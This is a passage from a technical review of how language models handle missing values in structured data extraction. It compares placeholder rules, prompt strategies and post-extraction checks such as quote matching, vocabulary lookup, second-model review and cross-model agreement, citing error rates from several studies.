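More detailed markers also give models more distinctions to get wrong. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* compared three prompts for the same 17 clinical features: one in ordinary prose, one that asked for quotations before the answers, and a questionnaire. Across 6,500 discharge summaries, 68.6% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not_documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

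Merging "no" with "not_documented" reduced the number of disagreements from 24,523 to 7,688. The study measured agreement between prompts and had no human reference record, so this drop doesn't show that the merged data are more accurate. It suggests that researchers should test the distinction directly if they need to separate a negative finding from a record that doesn't mention the condition, but can merge the two values if they only need a list of patients who have it.

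### Placeholders that look like data

A null marker is useless if it is also a possible answer. Suppose a survey gives masses for five of ten queens, averaging 0.8 g. If the model enters 0 for the five missing masses, the average falls to 0.4 g. A missing yes-or-no answer stored as "false" is even harder to notice, because "false" is one of only two normal values.

The prompt in *SO-Bench* has the same problem, since it would put "France" in the bumblebee record. Its rules for required fields cover five types:

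| Type of field | Entry when the value is missing | Can a later user recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "#" | Usually |
| Date | 1970-01-01 | Often, but it is a valid date |
| Number | 0, or the lowest permitted value if 0 is too low | Only if that number is impossible in practice |
| Yes or no | false | No |
| Enum | The first value on the list | No |

If the schema required a mass of at least 0.1 g, the bumblebee record would contain 0.1 g, which would look like a measurement. The same prompt can include the instruction "Never hallucinate values" because it treats these entries as placeholders.

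The benchmark's designers used the same rules to create the reference answers, so a model that follows them earns credit for "France". This is a consistent way to test whether models can follow instructions and fill a schema, but a poor rule for collecting data. A schema designer who has to use it can put "not_reported" first in every enum or make it the schema's default, which the prompt tells models to prefer.

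In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured the harm that treating unknown facts as normal can cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 1,200 synthetic emergency notes and marked each fact needed for a risk score as present, absent or unknown. A program then calculated the patient's risk category. One version of the program asked a simulated doctor about any unknown fact that could change the category, while another treated unknown facts as normal.

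Treating a missing test as normal can hide uncertainty about a patient's risk. In the HEART score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 mean moderate risk. Suppose a note supports 2 points but omits the result of the troponin test, a blood test for heart damage that can add up to 2 more. The true score could be anything from 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate. Assuming a normal result gives a score of 2, which puts the patient in the low-risk group.

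| Result | Unknown facts kept | Unknown facts treated as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Risk category too low | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Questions to the doctor per case | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Part of the benefit comes from the doctor's answers, which an extraction project may be unable to get. But the program could identify which questions were needed only because the record kept "unknown" separate from "absent". Only 52% of the 584 real case reports, where follow-up questions were not possible, contained enough information to determine the category. Treating the missing facts as normal gave the right category for 69%, but for only 22% of the reports that used the HEART score.

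### What developers' documentation recommends

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide promises developers need not worry about a model "omitting a required key, or hallucinating an invalid enum value". As with any constrained decoding, this guarantee covers only the form of the record. The guide also lists "No need for strongly worded prompts to achieve consistent formatting" as a benefit. Instructions about missing information are still necessary, because the schema can permit null but cannot specify when to use it.

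LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications with language models, warns in its *Guidelines* for extraction that a model "will be forced to make up information" if the schema does not let it decline. It also recommends worked examples in which the model should extract nothing. This advice is sensible, but the *Guidelines* include no measurements to support it.

An instruction to return default values can fail if the defaults are unclear. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer told GPT-5.2 to leave all fields "at their default values" if it could not extract anything meaningful. Given empty or meaningless input, the model returned an invoice full of invented values. The developer could not reproduce the problem through OpenAI's API, so the cause is uncertain. Naming the marker for each field in the instruction would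 at least make it less ambiguous.

### Tests of individual instructions

No study appears to have tested a full explicit-only rule by adding it to an otherwise identical prompt, running both prompts on real documents that lack some of the values, and reporting unsupported values and omissions together. The closest test of "do not infer" is Usman's. The instruction reduced invention in free text but had no effect on four of six models when the schema required an answer.

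The evidence for a null option is stronger. When the document contained no suitable items, Barali and Paudel's "N/A" option entirely removed the effect of requiring a list entry. In Moon's results, however, naming the option to abstain made small models use it far too often.

Requiring a quotation had mixed results. Wu and colleagues ran each extraction with a plain prompt and with one requiring a word-for-word quote for every value. Across two models and five versions of the records, the quote requirement changed F1 by between −0.019 and +0.011. It stopped Qwen-plus from inventing the abort threshold in three of the five versions. In the other two, the model supported the threshold with a real sentence about the 65 g limit that did not mention stopping the test. The requirement also introduced an error in one version, where Qwen-plus copied four accelerations in metres per second squared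 without converting them to g, perhaps because it kept too closely to the quoted text.

These changes are small and come from single runs, and Qwen-plus sometimes gave different answers to identical requests. The models also made few mistakes to begin with, so the experiment could not show a large improvement.

A small model may not quote its source accurately. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), only 54.0% of the model's quotes appeared word for word in the source when the prompt contained fixed examples. A prompt that used retrieval raised this to 59.5%, but fewer records met all the format requirements. Without examples, the model produced no usable quotes.

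Researchers also use examples to discourage invention. The prompt in *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records* gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 positive and negative examples for each of eight variables, to reduce hallucinations and stop the model from extracting too much. No study appears to have isolated the effect of a worked example with blank fields. A good test would compare a fully completed example with one that has several nulls, both from the same document type. Both examples should use invented names, because models can copy an example's contents into real records, as GPT-4o did in the study of species interactions.

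Asking a model to check its work may help too. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) added a verification step to a prompt that already included reasoning steps. F1 for one field, symptom onset, rose from 0.86 to 0.94. The researchers added the step to reduce hallucinations, but F1 can also rise when a model finds values it had missed.

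Small differences in wording can change how a model handles information missing from the source text. During development of the three clinical prompts, the questionnaire version often produced "no" where the other two produced "not_documented", for example on cognitive impairment. A larger model rewrote the questionnaire to address such patterns, and the number of targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75, though agreement among the three prompts does not prove that "not_documented" was right.

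### Chain-of-thought and self-reflection in systematic reviews

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested general prompting strategies rather than rules about missing values. In May and June 2024, they had three models extract data from 36 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each session covered 504 background items, such as study design, and 208 outcome items, such as deaths.

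The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step". The self-reflection prompt asked the model to look for problems in its previous answer and improve it. Human reviewers classed an error as missing if the model left out information that was in the paper, and as fabricated if they considered the data a hallucination.

The table gives the number of items with each error in the first session. Each cell lists the original prompt, then chain-of-thought, then self-reflection.

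| Data and model | Missing | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Background, ChatGPT-4o | 46 / 60 / 61 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Background, Claude 3 Sonnet | 15 / 22 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Background, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 / 25 / 15 | 11 / 4 / 1 |
| Outcomes, ChatGPT-4o | 62 / 63 / 77 | 2 / 5 / 2 |
| Outcomes, Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 / 31 / 41 | 2 / 3 / 2 |
| Outcomes, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 / 126 / 73 | 1 / 5 / 0 |
| All 2,136 items | 298 / 327 / 277 | 19 / 21 / 9 |

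Neither strategy changed the total number of missing items much. Fabrication affected at most 1% of items with any prompt. Self-reflection cut the number of fabricated items from 19 to 9, but that drop came from one model's background data. Self-reflection also raised the average time for background data from 29–40 seconds per article to 59–98 seconds.

Oami and colleagues mainly report each error type as a share of errors, which is easy to mistake for a share of all items. With the original prompt, ChatGPT-4o made 79 errors on background data in the first session, of which 2 were fabrications. That is 2.5% of its errors but only 0.4% of the 504 items.

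Comparing only shares of errors can also obscure an improvement. When self-reflection replaced the original prompt, the number of missing values in Gemini's outcome data fell from 136 to 73, but their share of errors fell only from 95.8% to 91.3%. The self-reflection prompt increased the number of missing outcomes for both ChatGPT-4o and Claude, however.

The error counts do not show how often a model invented a value when the paper did not report one. If only 100 of the 2,136 items lacked a value, and all 19 fabrications were among those 100, the fabrication rate on those items would be 19%, compared with 0.9% across all items. All three models are more than two years old.

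### What a stricter rule costs

A stricter rule can turn unsupported values into blanks, but it can also remove correct values. Wu and colleagues enforced their quotation requirement with a program that replaced a value with null if its quote failed a check. Across all the runs, the program removed 8 wrong values and 53 correct ones. Many of those 53 had abbreviated or incomplete quotes.

Telling a model not to infer would not address omissions, which are the bigger problem for some tasks. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested how well models list a patient's current medicines. In all 20 combinations of model and input format, average precision was at least as high as average recall, and the models left out real medicines more often than they invented them. Long names were a particular weakness. Among the medicines that Mistral 7B omitted with one input format, 37% had names of more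 than 50 characters, compared with 22% of those it found.

Models can also make opposite errors on similar fields, extracting wrong values or missing correct ones. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* studied breast-cancer pathology reports. With a prompt without examples, GPT-4o mini's precision was below 60% for one tumour marker, HER2, while GPT-5 nano's recall was about 62% for another, the oestrogen receptor. A stricter rule might improve GPT-4o mini's precision but reduce GPT-5 nano's recall further. The researchers did not count hallucinations directly, so low precision is only indirect evidence of invention.

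Studies often don't report the figures needed to judge this trade-off. In *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 117 publications and found that the arrival of large language models coincided with poorer reporting of results, especially recall. Without recall figures, a reader cannot tell whether a prompt that produces few false values does so by leaving out true ones.

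### Measuring both errors

Two rates like those in EviBench can describe this trade-off for extraction. The unsupported-value rate is how often the model fills a field when the source has no value for it. The omission rate is how often the model leaves a field blank when the source has a value for it.

Suppose a test set has 600 fields, of which 200 have no value in the source, and two prompts give these results:

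| Error | Loose prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Filled a field with no value in the source | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Left a field blank despite a value in the source | 8 of 400 (2%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The strict prompt prevents 60 unsupported values and adds 32 omissions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm from each error and on how many blanks the full collection contains. Let q be the share of fields with no value in the source, and let one unsupported value do as much harm as w omissions. The strict prompt is better when

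0.30qw > 0.08(1 − q)

In the test set, one-third of fields lack a value (q = 1/3), so the strict prompt is better if w is more than about 0.53. If only 10% of fields in the full collection lack a value, w has to exceed 2.4. The strict prompt could therefore improve results on a collection with many gaps but worsen them on one with few.

The harm from an omission also depends on whether anyone can fill the gap. In Vera Zúñiga's study, the small model Qwen3.5-9B missed 17% of the negative findings in the notes. It marked them as unknown, so the program could ask the simulated doctor about them, and the final risk category was still correct in 99.8% of cases. In a project where nobody checks the output, those findings would stay missing.

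Wrong values in fields that do have an answer need a separate count, because the two rates leave them out. A strict prompt may replace some of these wrong values with null, which is a smaller loss than replacing a correct value. Comparing the prompts' outputs field by field shows which values the stricter prompt removed and how many were correct.

Test sets should include documents that lack the requested information in different ways. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) built a separate test from passages of court judgments that did not contain the requested information, and Llama 2 7B performed very poorly on it. Documents that contain something resembling an answer may be harder, so a bumblebee test set should also include reports that give a publication year but no survey year, or a researcher's address but no survey location. Deleting a value from a real document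 can create another test case if no other passage reveals the value.

Human annotators should recheck any value that a model finds in a field they marked blank, since they may have missed it. If another model does the checking, its prompt should explicitly tell it to look for both unsupported values and omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a model that compared clinical notes with transcripts. Its original prompt told it not to flag information missing from the note. Deleting that instruction did not help, but adding one to flag important omissions did.

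A test with few blank fields cannot rule out a low rate of unsupported values. If a model fills none of 60 blank fields, the true rate could still be about 5%. Running each prompt several times helps separate real differences between prompts from chance variation. In the sepsis study, ChatGPT-4o gave consistent answers across three sessions with the same prompt for only 44.8% of outcome items.

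## Checks after extraction: source matching, vocabulary lookup, second models and agreement

Even a careful prompt lets some unsupported values through, so many projects test each value after extraction and reject those that fail. These tests can keep an unsupported value or reject a correct one.

Suppose a model fills 710 fields, 650 of them correctly and 60 with unsupported values. A check then rejects 48 of the unsupported values and 13 of the correct ones:

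| | Before the check | Rejected | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 650 | 13 | 637 |
| Unsupported values | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Share correct | 91.5% | | 98.2% |

The check removes 80% of the unsupported values but also rejects 2% of the correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many unsupported values the model entered. If it had entered only 6, a check with the same rates would remove about 5 of them and still reject 13 correct values. A check that helps with a weak model may therefore do more harm than good with a better one.

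### Searching the source for evidence

Source matching starts in the prompt, which asks the model to return an evidence span with every value. Software then compares that span with the document:

1. It removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as curly quotation marks, long dashes and repeated spaces.
2. It searches the document for the span as one unbroken run of characters.
3. If that fails, it finds the most similar passage and calculates how similar it is.
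4. If the passage is similar enough, it replaces the model's version with the document's own words. Otherwise, it rejects the value.
5. It tests whether the passage supports the value for that field.

The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also requires each quotation to have at least two words and eight characters. A shorter quotation proves little, because a short string such as "0.8" may occur many times in a report.

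Exact matching alone can reject most of a model's quotations. *EVis+* (2026), a system for exploring geoscience literature, produced 1,338 quoted passages. Only 24.1% matched a source exactly, ignoring case, punctuation and hyphenation. Another 41.9% were at least 90% similar to a source passage, 26.8% were 60% to 90% similar, and 7.3% had no match. Accepting every passage that is at least 60% similar would keep most of them, but the loosest paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

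Other models copy more faithfully, especially when the quotations are short. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used the model MiMo-v2.5 to extract traits from Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 plant and animal species. The quotations averaged 17 characters, and an exact search for them rejected 9.46% of the 10.8 million candidate values. A later audit found exact matches for only 90.12% of the quotations in the finished database, although all of them should have passed the same test. Either the filter missed some mismatches, or the two checks compared the text differently.

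Approximate matching is risky for short values. "0.8 g" and "0.3 g" share four of their five characters, so they would match at a threshold of 80%. Numbers, dates and words such as "not" need an exact comparison even when the surrounding text doesn't.

Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, avoided this problem by storing only the document's own words. They used Gemini Flash 2.0 to find the passage in Slovak criminal verdicts that describes what the offender did. Software then located the closest match in the verdict and stored that instead of the model's version. Of 100 model outputs, 26 were identical to the source, 71 were 95% to 99% similar, and the worst was between 80% and 89% similar.

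The researchers state that this step "effectively eliminated hallucinations". It does prevent invented wording, because the stored text can come only from the verdict, but it doesn't check whether the model chose the right passage. In a test on 400 verdicts, the model returned a passage for 98.75% of them, but only 91.75% of the verdicts had a returned passage that closely matched the one law students had marked.

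A quotation can also fail to match because the model has joined two real passages. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (Duran, Tobler and Vallières, 2026), GPT-6 Luna searched web pages for evidence of which hospitals use which software. About one in eleven of its quotations left out text from the middle. If at least 75% of the characters matched the page, software restored the missing text. Another model call then read the whole page, which is a sensible precaution because the missing words may change the meaning.

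The clearest measurements come from legal citations, which have a more regular form than most values. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had DeepSeek V3 list the laws and rulings behind each issue in Italian tax-court judgments. Their software accepted a citation if its text appeared in the judgment or if it had the same standard identifier as a citation there. If neither matched, the software searched for the citation's number and then for its year within 100 characters. Legal principles have no number, so they had to appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles two experts had drawn up.

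In 50 judgments, this filter removed 29 of 31 invented citations and only 7 of 233 valid ones. The share of invented citations fell from 11.7% to 0.9%. The two invented citations the filter missed combined a number and year from the judgment with the wrong court. However, the researchers defined "invented" broadly, and 12 of the 31 were terms that appeared in the judgment but were not legal principles.

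### Real text that supports something else

After this filter, nearly all the citations were real, but the experts considered only about 73% of them relevant to the issue the model had attached them to. In an extraction project, the equivalent error is putting real text in the wrong field.

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, measured how much it helps to test for support as well as for a match. They extracted 39,964 statements from 2,000 papers, each linking two things, such as a climate model and its atmospheric component. Every statement came with a quotation. They recorded the result of each check separately, which makes it possible to work out what each would have removed alone:

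| Check | Wrong statements removed | Correct statements removed | Share correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 94.05% |
| The quotation is in the paper | About 220 | About 1,360 | 94.38% |
| The statement fits the permitted types | About 730 | About 10,320 | 94.29% |
| The quotation supports the statement | About 2,010 | About 5,520 | 98.86% |

Searching the source for each quotation barely changed accuracy, because most of the wrong statements came with real quotations. The search also removed about six correct statements for every wrong one, presumably because many of the correct ones had slightly inexact quotations. The search still helps a person trace a statement to its source.

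The support test removed about 84% of the wrong statements but also about 15% of the correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which statements were correct using almost the same question as the support test, so the comparison favours that test. Human annotators reached a similar result for the statements that passed all three checks, judging 625 of 631 correct by majority vote.

Rules for individual fields can also catch misplaced text. Wu and colleagues first checked that each value's numbers and units agreed with its quotation. A value of 65 g, wrongly extracted as the threshold for aborting a vibration test, passed this check because the quoted sentence contained "65 g". Only a rule that the quotation must mention aborting removed it. The researchers wrote that rule after seeing the error, so the result doesn't show how well such rules catch unanticipated errors.

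For invoices and similar documents, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends checking that the value appears near a label such as "Amount Due:" and that the line items add up to the subtotal. A wrong value can still pass both checks if it is beside the right label and the sums agree.

Converted values need a different test because the result may not appear in the source. If a report gives a queen's mass as 800 mg and the record has 0.8 g, the evidence span should contain "800 mg", and software can repeat the conversion to check the result. The rules in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* require both the original amount and the conversion factor to be stated.

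Some software reports where a value appears on the page instead of giving a quotation. In LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues counted a location as correct only if the value was also correct. The company's own product scored best, with an F1 of 84.9% for finding the right page but only 46.4% for marking the right words. The general-purpose models and coding agents returned no locations. A page number helps a human reviewer, but on a crowded form the reviewer must still choose among many similar numbers.

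### Looking values up

Vocabulary lookup compares a value with a list of existing names or codes. The software puts the value in a standard form, searches the list, and stores the identifier of the matching entry. If it finds no match, it rejects the value. For numbers, it instead rejects values outside a permitted range.

Lookup catches many values that are not real or are of the wrong kind. In the study of species interactions, it removed the genes and environments that GPT-4o had returned as organisms. It would also catch the SNOMED CT codes that don't exist, but not the larger number of real codes that had the wrong meaning.

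This weakness is serious for unsupported values because a model that guesses from general knowledge will usually guess something that exists. Lookup compares the value with a list of known terms without checking whether the document supports it. "United Kingdom" and "Apidae" would both pass for the bumblebee note, because lists of countries include the first and insect databases include the second.

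Lookup adds even less when the model has the list. In Wang's study, the prompt summarised the permitted values, and the vocabulary filter rejected only 0.09% of candidates, about a hundredth as many as the search for quotations rejected. If constrained decoding enforces an enum, a later lookup in the same list can't reject anything.

A vocabulary can also define which entries fit together. Acharya and colleagues give the example of CAM6, the atmospheric component of the climate model CESM2. An extraction that makes CESM2 a component of CAM6 uses only real names, but their software rejects it because only a model can have components. Such a check also rejects facts that the vocabulary's designers did not plan for. Of the 11,050 statements this check removed, 93.4% were correct according to the text. Not fitting the database is a reason to leave a statement out of it, but it is not evidence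 that the language model invented the statement.

### Review by a second model

A second model can read the source and the extracted value and try to judge whether the source supports the value, which a text search can't do. How well this works seems to depend heavily on how much the model has to check at once.

Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, ran a demanding test of a model as a checker in autumn 2024. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the data that a human reviewer had extracted from ten documents about health and urban planning, along with the review's protocol and the documents in batches of five. The model found 2 of the 39 errors they had deliberately inserted in the data, which included wrong dates, swapped columns and random sentences.

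The reviewer also confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates, and it cited page numbers as the source of entries that the researchers had swapped between documents. It named a source page for two of the random sentences. A reviewer's page reference therefore needs the same source search as the original value.

That result came from one old model, ten documents and a single prompt covering many tasks. Narrower questions give better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 1,000 of Acharya and colleagues' statements one at a time, each with its quotation, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 97.7% of the time. Corrected for chance, it agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

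A model can give inconsistent answers even to a narrow question. Duran and colleagues found the same customer testimonial on several web pages, each under a different company's name. They asked a model whether each page showed that company using the product, and it answered yes for three pages and no for a fourth.

They responded by having five calls to the same model vote on each relation, after a series of less compute-intensive checks. The extraction model had proposed 6,428 relations between organisations and products, of which about 75% were correct. After all the checks, 94% of the remaining relations were correct, but only 71% of the correct ones had survived. These rates imply that the checks removed about 1,400 wrong relations and about as many correct ones. That loss of correct relations may be acceptable in a catalogue where a false customer does more harm than a missing one, but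 it would be too great for most scientific datasets.

A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also drafted the reference answers, and 14% of the verdicts changed when Claude Opus 5 rechecked them. If strong models disagree this often about what a page supports, precision figures based on their verdicts are less certain than they look.

Which model reviews an extraction can matter more than whether it is reviewed at all. Wu and colleagues had two models review each other's records. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 5 of Qwen-plus's 7 errors and raised no false alarms. Qwen-plus missed both of DeepSeek's errors and flagged 13 correct fields. In three cases, its review called for adding the 65 g abort threshold that Qwen-plus had itself wrongly inferred. Nine errors are too few to rank the models, but these three cases show that a reviewer can reintroduce an unsupported value.

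### Detectors trained to find unsupported text

Some developers train a small model for this one task. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, tested such detectors on replies that models write after calling a tool, such as a weather service or a database. The tool's output is the source, and the reply should contain what the tool returned and nothing else. The test set has 11,606 examples. The table shows F1 for recognising three kinds of error:

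| Detector | Unsupported addition | Contradiction | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 68.9% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt only | 67.9% | 54.7% | 37.8% |
| Kimi 2.6, prompt only | 70.8% | 55.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on answers from documents | 78.0% | 70.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on ToolHACE | 96.4% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| The same detector, Russian test | 49.1% | 29.5% | 0.8% |

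A 2-billion-parameter model trained on examples of the same kind far outperformed the general-purpose models. The last row shows that little of this skill carried over to another language. Training on a different collection, RAGTruth, helped the detector recognise unsupported additions but left it almost unable to recognise omissions.

Much of the advantage may come from how the researchers made the examples. They created most of the errors by deleting fields from the tool's output, changing its values or adding a sentence to the reply. They used the same methods for the training and test sets, so a detector can learn the traces these methods leave. The researchers found and removed one such trace, a closing offer beginning "Would you like" that appeared in 99% of the examples of one error type, but others may remain. None of the general-purpose models was among the strongest available in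 late 2026, so a prompt alone can probably do better than the table shows.

Ivanov and colleagues also report that worked examples in the prompt sharply reduced the general-purpose models' ability to mark the exact unsupported words, but their results table doesn't support this. GPT-4o's average rose slightly, and the other two models' averages fell by less than two points.

Extraction projects should test a detector on their own records. The test set needs unsupported values that a model produced, because deliberately inserted errors may be easier to spot.

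### Agreement between runs or models

In an agreement check, the software extracts each value several times, puts the answers in a standard form, and accepts a value only if enough of them match, so no judge is needed. Filling one run's gaps with values from another is a different method, and it produced more unsupported answers in the study of fisheries papers.

Running the same model again mainly removes random errors. When Wu and colleagues ran identical requests twice, DeepSeek returned the same value for all 76 fields on every repeated input, including the fields it had got wrong. Qwen-plus changed its answer for the order of some tests but gave the same false abort threshold each time. Perfect agreement can even be a sign of invention, as when GPT-3.5 invented identical cancer cases for blank pathology reports.

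Comparing different models provides a better test. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Each model extracted 22 fields from 91 papers about AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 45.6% of the items. Of those shared answers, 85.8% matched the experts' reference exactly and 95.3% matched it in meaning.

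Agreement between models was a less reliable sign of a correct answer for harder fields. When all four models agreed, 96.6% of answers were an exact match for simple fields, 73.2% for fields of medium difficulty and 38.1% for the hardest fields, which asked about research methods. The last figure is based on 21 items, because the models rarely agreed on those fields.

In 43 cases, all four models gave the same answer, which was still wrong after the researchers allowed for differences in wording. The researchers also note that the models agreed with one another more than with the experts, which suggests shared errors. However, part of that gap comes from formatting, because the models consistently used a different label from the reference for the type of AI in each paper.

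Shared errors limit the method because agreement is strong evidence only if the models err independently. Suppose each of four models invents a country in 20% of the reports that don't name one. If the models were independent, all four would invent one in

0.2⁴ = 0.16%

of those reports. Now suppose that 10% of the reports contain a misleading hint, such as a British researcher's address. With the hint, each model has a 90% chance of inventing a country, and without it about 12%. The average for each model is still about 20%, but all four now invent a country in

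0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.12⁴ ≈ 6.6%

of the reports, about 40 times as often. They will probably choose the same country as well, because they have the same hint.

Sanlier and colleagues could not measure how often models agree on an unsupported value. Their reference did not include a test for values missing from a paper, and they left out the eight items for which all four models answered "not reported". Their accuracy figures therefore apply mainly to fields with an answer.

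Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors, but not those from common training text or a hint in the document. Zhang and colleagues combined systems from different families to prepare their reference records because, they write, "same-family systems share mistakes".

Unlike source matching, agreement between models can expose omissions. Wu and colleagues inserted 16 errors into one model's record, in fields that a later calculation used. When they accepted any value that passed either the quotation check or the comparison with the other model, two errors got through. One was a list of test directions with a missing entry, which passed the quotation check because the remaining entries were all in the source. Requiring the models to agree stopped all 16 errors and none of 23 correct records. Requiring both checks to pass also stopped all 16 errors, but it stopped 4 of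 the correct records too.

That test flatters agreement, because the researchers put the errors into only one model's output. The other model had no chance to share them.

### Confidence thresholds

Agreement, votes and similarity scores can all serve as measures of confidence. A project can accept values that score above some threshold and reject the rest. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted values, but it also lowers coverage, the share of values accepted. A project can choose a threshold by plotting the error rate against coverage at each one.

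*BatteryLake* (2026), a system that extracts information about battery experiments, states the goal as filling as many fields as possible while keeping errors under a limit:

maximise P(v ≠ ⊥) subject to P(v ≠ v* | v ≠ ⊥) ≤ ε

Here v is the extracted value, v* is the correct one, ⊥ is a blank and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. This definition lowers coverage for every blank, even a correct one. If 30% of fields have no value in the source, a perfect system reaches only 70% coverage, and raising coverage further can only add unsupported values.

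The brain-imaging study gives three points on such a curve:

| Accept a value if | Coverage | Error, exact match | Error, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 45.6% | 14.2% | 4.7% |
| At least three agree | 62.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% |
| One answer is the most common | 78.3% | 32.7% | 14.3% |

A single agreement threshold for all fields ignores useful information about how difficult each field is. Accepting only simple fields on which all four models agreed gave an exact-match error rate of 3.4% at 26.3% coverage. The difficult fields needed human review at every level of agreement.

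Duran and colleagues originally rejected a relation if any required criterion got fewer than half the votes. They improved their curve by calculating a score from all the votes instead. This let them keep 90% of the correct relations, up from 71%, while precision fell only from 94% to 90%. By these rates, the new setting keeps about 900 more correct relations and about 260 more wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence is easier to obtain but needs testing before anyone relies on it. In Wang's database, MiMo-v2.5 labelled 81.57% of values "high" and the rest "medium". For several traits given as numbers in the text, such as water acidity, more than 99% of values were labelled "high", compared with 41% to 67% for traits that require inference, such as growth rate. This pattern is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often either label is wrong. In a separate audit of 100 values, every quotation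 supported its value, so there were no errors to compare with the labels.

The project's staff should set the threshold for any score using documents they have checked by hand, including many that lack the value. A threshold chosen only on documents that contain the value will be too lenient when it is missing. Staff also need to retest the threshold whenever the model, the prompt or the type of document changes.

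### What to do with a rejected value

Rejection doesn't have to mean deletion. A project has four main options:

| Option | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the field blank | The collection is large and a gap does little harm | Losing correct values |
| Ask a model again | The failure has a specific cause, such as a broken quotation or a missing unit | Getting a new invention that passes |
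| Send it to a person | An error would be costly and the queue is short | A queue that nobody reads |
| Store it separately as inferred | The value is useful but the source doesn't support it | Users treating it as extracted data |

A blank left by a check should be marked as such. Otherwise, a later user will think the source lacked the information, when the value may have been correct and only its quotation inexact. This was true of most of the values that Wu and colleagues' check blanked.

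Retries work best when they are narrow. Wu and colleagues resent only the fields whose quotations had failed, with only the relevant part of the records. This corrected the accelerations that Qwen-plus had failed to convert to g, an error that had made every level almost ten times too high. Piccioli and colleagues reran whole judgments, but only when the output had a syntax error or broke the schema, which happened in less than 5% of cases. Repeating a request until the output passes is reasonable for formatting. When a value is missing, however, it means accepting whatever the model eventually produces, as the automatic retries in *Padding to k* did. Retries should therefore allow null and be limited in number.

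A person can often settle a disputed value quickly if the software shows the candidate answers. In the brain-imaging study, all four models gave different answers for 345 items, but for 96.2% of those items, one of the answers had the same meaning as the reference. Sanlier and colleagues estimate that accepting unanimous answers and quickly checking those that three of the four models agreed on would cut reviewers' work by about 59%. They assumed, but did not measure, that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review.

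In the example of 710 values, a reviewer who reads the 61 rejected ones can restore the 13 that were correct. The 12 unsupported values that passed the check will stay in the data, so the reviewer should read a random sample of accepted values too.

Extracted values also have to be reviewed before people use them. Wang's system puts traits such as toxicity to pets in a priority queue for review, but none of these 428,668 values had been reviewed when the paper appeared. The public database included them anyway, with a disclaimer and a field marking them as unreviewed. Withholding such values until someone has checked them would be safer, though a flag may be enough for less important fields. Wu and colleagues stopped a calculation only if it used a rejected value, and only flagged other rejected values.

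Storing a value as inferred suits additions that are probably true and easy to verify, such as the bumblebee's family:

```json
{
  "family": null,
  "family_inferred": "Apidae",
  "family_inferred_from": "taxonomic database"
}
```

The last two fields are useful for comparing families across surveys, and anyone who wants only what the note contains can ignore them. The same approach suits the country poorly, because no reference work can confirm the guess "United Kingdom".

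Whichever option a project chooses, it should log each rejected value and the reason for rejecting it. Duran and colleagues did this, so they could trace where their system lost correct relations without rerunning it. Acharya and colleagues stored the result of every check on every statement, even those another check had already rejected, so they could compare all eight combinations of their three checks on the same data.
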